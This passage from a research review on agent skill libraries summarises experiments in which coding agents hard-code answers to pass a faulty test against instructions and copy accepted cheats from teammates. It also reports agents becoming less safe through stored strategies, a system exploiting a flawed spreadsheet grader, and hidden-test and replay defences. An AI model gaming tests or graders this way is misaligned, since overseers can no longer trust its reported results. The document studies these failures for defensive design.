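*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how bad solutions spread, from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code specially for the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

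Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when this record was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to one sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw cheating code that had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

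That last comparison could exaggerate the effect, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. Among GPT-5.6 Luna's agents, 44% cheated when they could see no accepted cheat and 96% when they could see one. With GPT-4.1 the two shares were 9% and 86%, and with GPT-5.6 Terra they were 17% and 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials with an accepted cheat in view.

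Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped it from spreading, because its code still showed agents how to pass the test. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

A skill library resembles this record, since storing a skill marks it as accepted. The three scores could easily let a cheat into the library. The first cheat could score well on diversity because it is unlike anything already stored, on efficiency because it can be very short, and on outcome consistency because its descriptor, "makes the tests pass", is accurate. A private library would not prevent the problem. When Vaid presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, and all 84 did when it came from a teammate.

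The evidence is weaker on whether cheating carries over to new tasks, which a library would make possible. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a gap that chance could explain. Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents and attached no labels to the code. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

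A stored skill falls somewhere between a record and notes. It contains working code, but the agent comes across it while doing a different task. Code that returns one wrong answer for one input won't help with that task, but a skill that reads the expected answers from any test file would. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat in a shared memory has lasting effects.

### Useful experience that makes an agent less safe

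Agents can become less safe by storing experience that contains no cheating. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down strategies from them. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The baseline was a prompt without strategies, so other text about coding might have had some of the same effect. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as references rather than rules raised refusals only to 66.9%.

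The change can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with good ratings. With an implicit reward, an agent could learn a similar lesson from a single misleading success.

Shao and colleagues also tested tools that agents wrote in one task and could reuse in another. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive into a folder, then use it on an archive with a file path that leads outside the folder. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, 34.5% with a vulnerable tool and 31.0% with a sound tool used without the necessary checks. Testing tools as they enter the library could catch only the vulnerable ones. The descriptor "unpack this archive" was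 accurate in the first task, so a perfect consistency score on ordinary archives is little evidence of how safely the tool handles a malicious one.

### Tests that the agent can't see

Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, though none of the experiments tried this. Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026) show why hidden tests matter in *EvoSkill v2*. In their system, one agent attempts tasks, and a second agent reads the attempts on training tasks and rewrites the first agent's skills. On spreadsheet problems, the number of training tasks that the first agent solved in all three attempts rose from 10 of 57 without skills to 36 after two rounds of rewriting. On tasks hidden from the second agent, it rose from 5 of 57 to 10, so anyone who looked only at the training tasks would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

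Hidden tests don't help if the grader is faulty. An earlier version of EvoSkill v2 exposed a flaw in the spreadsheet grader, which compared the values saved beside formulas without recalculating them. The system wrote a skill that told the agent to repair the formula text and never recalculate. The researchers then fixed the grader.

### Retesting, old versions and replay

Repeated checks seem to help stored skills last. SKILL.nb, which keeps earlier versions and checks each step, still succeeded on 91.7% of its initially successful tasks when it ran them three more times, 15.5 points above the next best system. Its repairs caused new failures in 4.2% of cases, compared with 15.0–17.0% for other systems that stored experience. These experiments tested the whole system, so they don't show how much the version records contributed, but they support RATs' practice of continuing to promote and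 hide skills already in the library.

Before accepting a change to a skill, Designer-RSI runs the old and new versions on the same requests, with the same stock images and starting document, and a judge compares the results in both orders. For a new skill, the judge compares the results with those of an agent that has no skills. To be accepted, a change must win on at least one request and lose on none. Over five rounds, the system accepted 200 changes and rejected 167.

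This rule reduces the effect of a noisy judge but doesn't remove it. Suppose a change makes no real difference, but noise gives it a 10% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing on each request. With five requests, it passes with probability $0.9^5 - 0.8^5$, or about 26%. With 20 requests, this falls to 11%. But the probability of passing also falls for a good change that wins 30% of the time and loses 10%, from 51% to 12%, because a single loss rejects it.

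Replaying a skill on a few related requests can also miss harm to the agent's work on other kinds of request. After the fourth round, the agent met at least 30% of the requirements on 90% of 200 separate test requests, compared with 94% without skills. The researchers attribute the drop to new skills that the system had tested only on the kind of request that prompted them. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the explanation is plausible. After another round of revisions, the figure was 98%.

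EvoSkill v2 instead accepts every rewrite. Huang and colleagues argue that scores from single attempts are too noisy to decide which changes to keep. In their spreadsheet experiment, between 7% and 21% of tasks had mixed results over three attempts. Two competing systems, SkillOpt and SkillBoost, rejected changes because of differences of two tasks or fewer. EvoSkill v2 passed 126 of 312 hidden attempts, compared with 102 and 101 for those systems. It also gave its skill writer better tools, a longer memory and more attempts to study, so the comparison doesn't show that accepting every rewrite caused the higher score. Designer-RSI wasn't tested without its replay check either.

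EvoSkill v2 can accept a bad rewrite because the next round's task scores are likely to expose it, and the writer can then restore an earlier version. An agent without a task reward doesn't get those scores, so it has more reason to check a change before accepting it. Designer-RSI shows that a judge can do this without correct answers, but the method needs realistic requests and a way to restart from the same conditions. In Civilization V, an agent could save the game at several points and run the old and new skills from each one. The judge would still have to decide which outcome was better, and the benefit of a setup move might not appear for another 20 turns.
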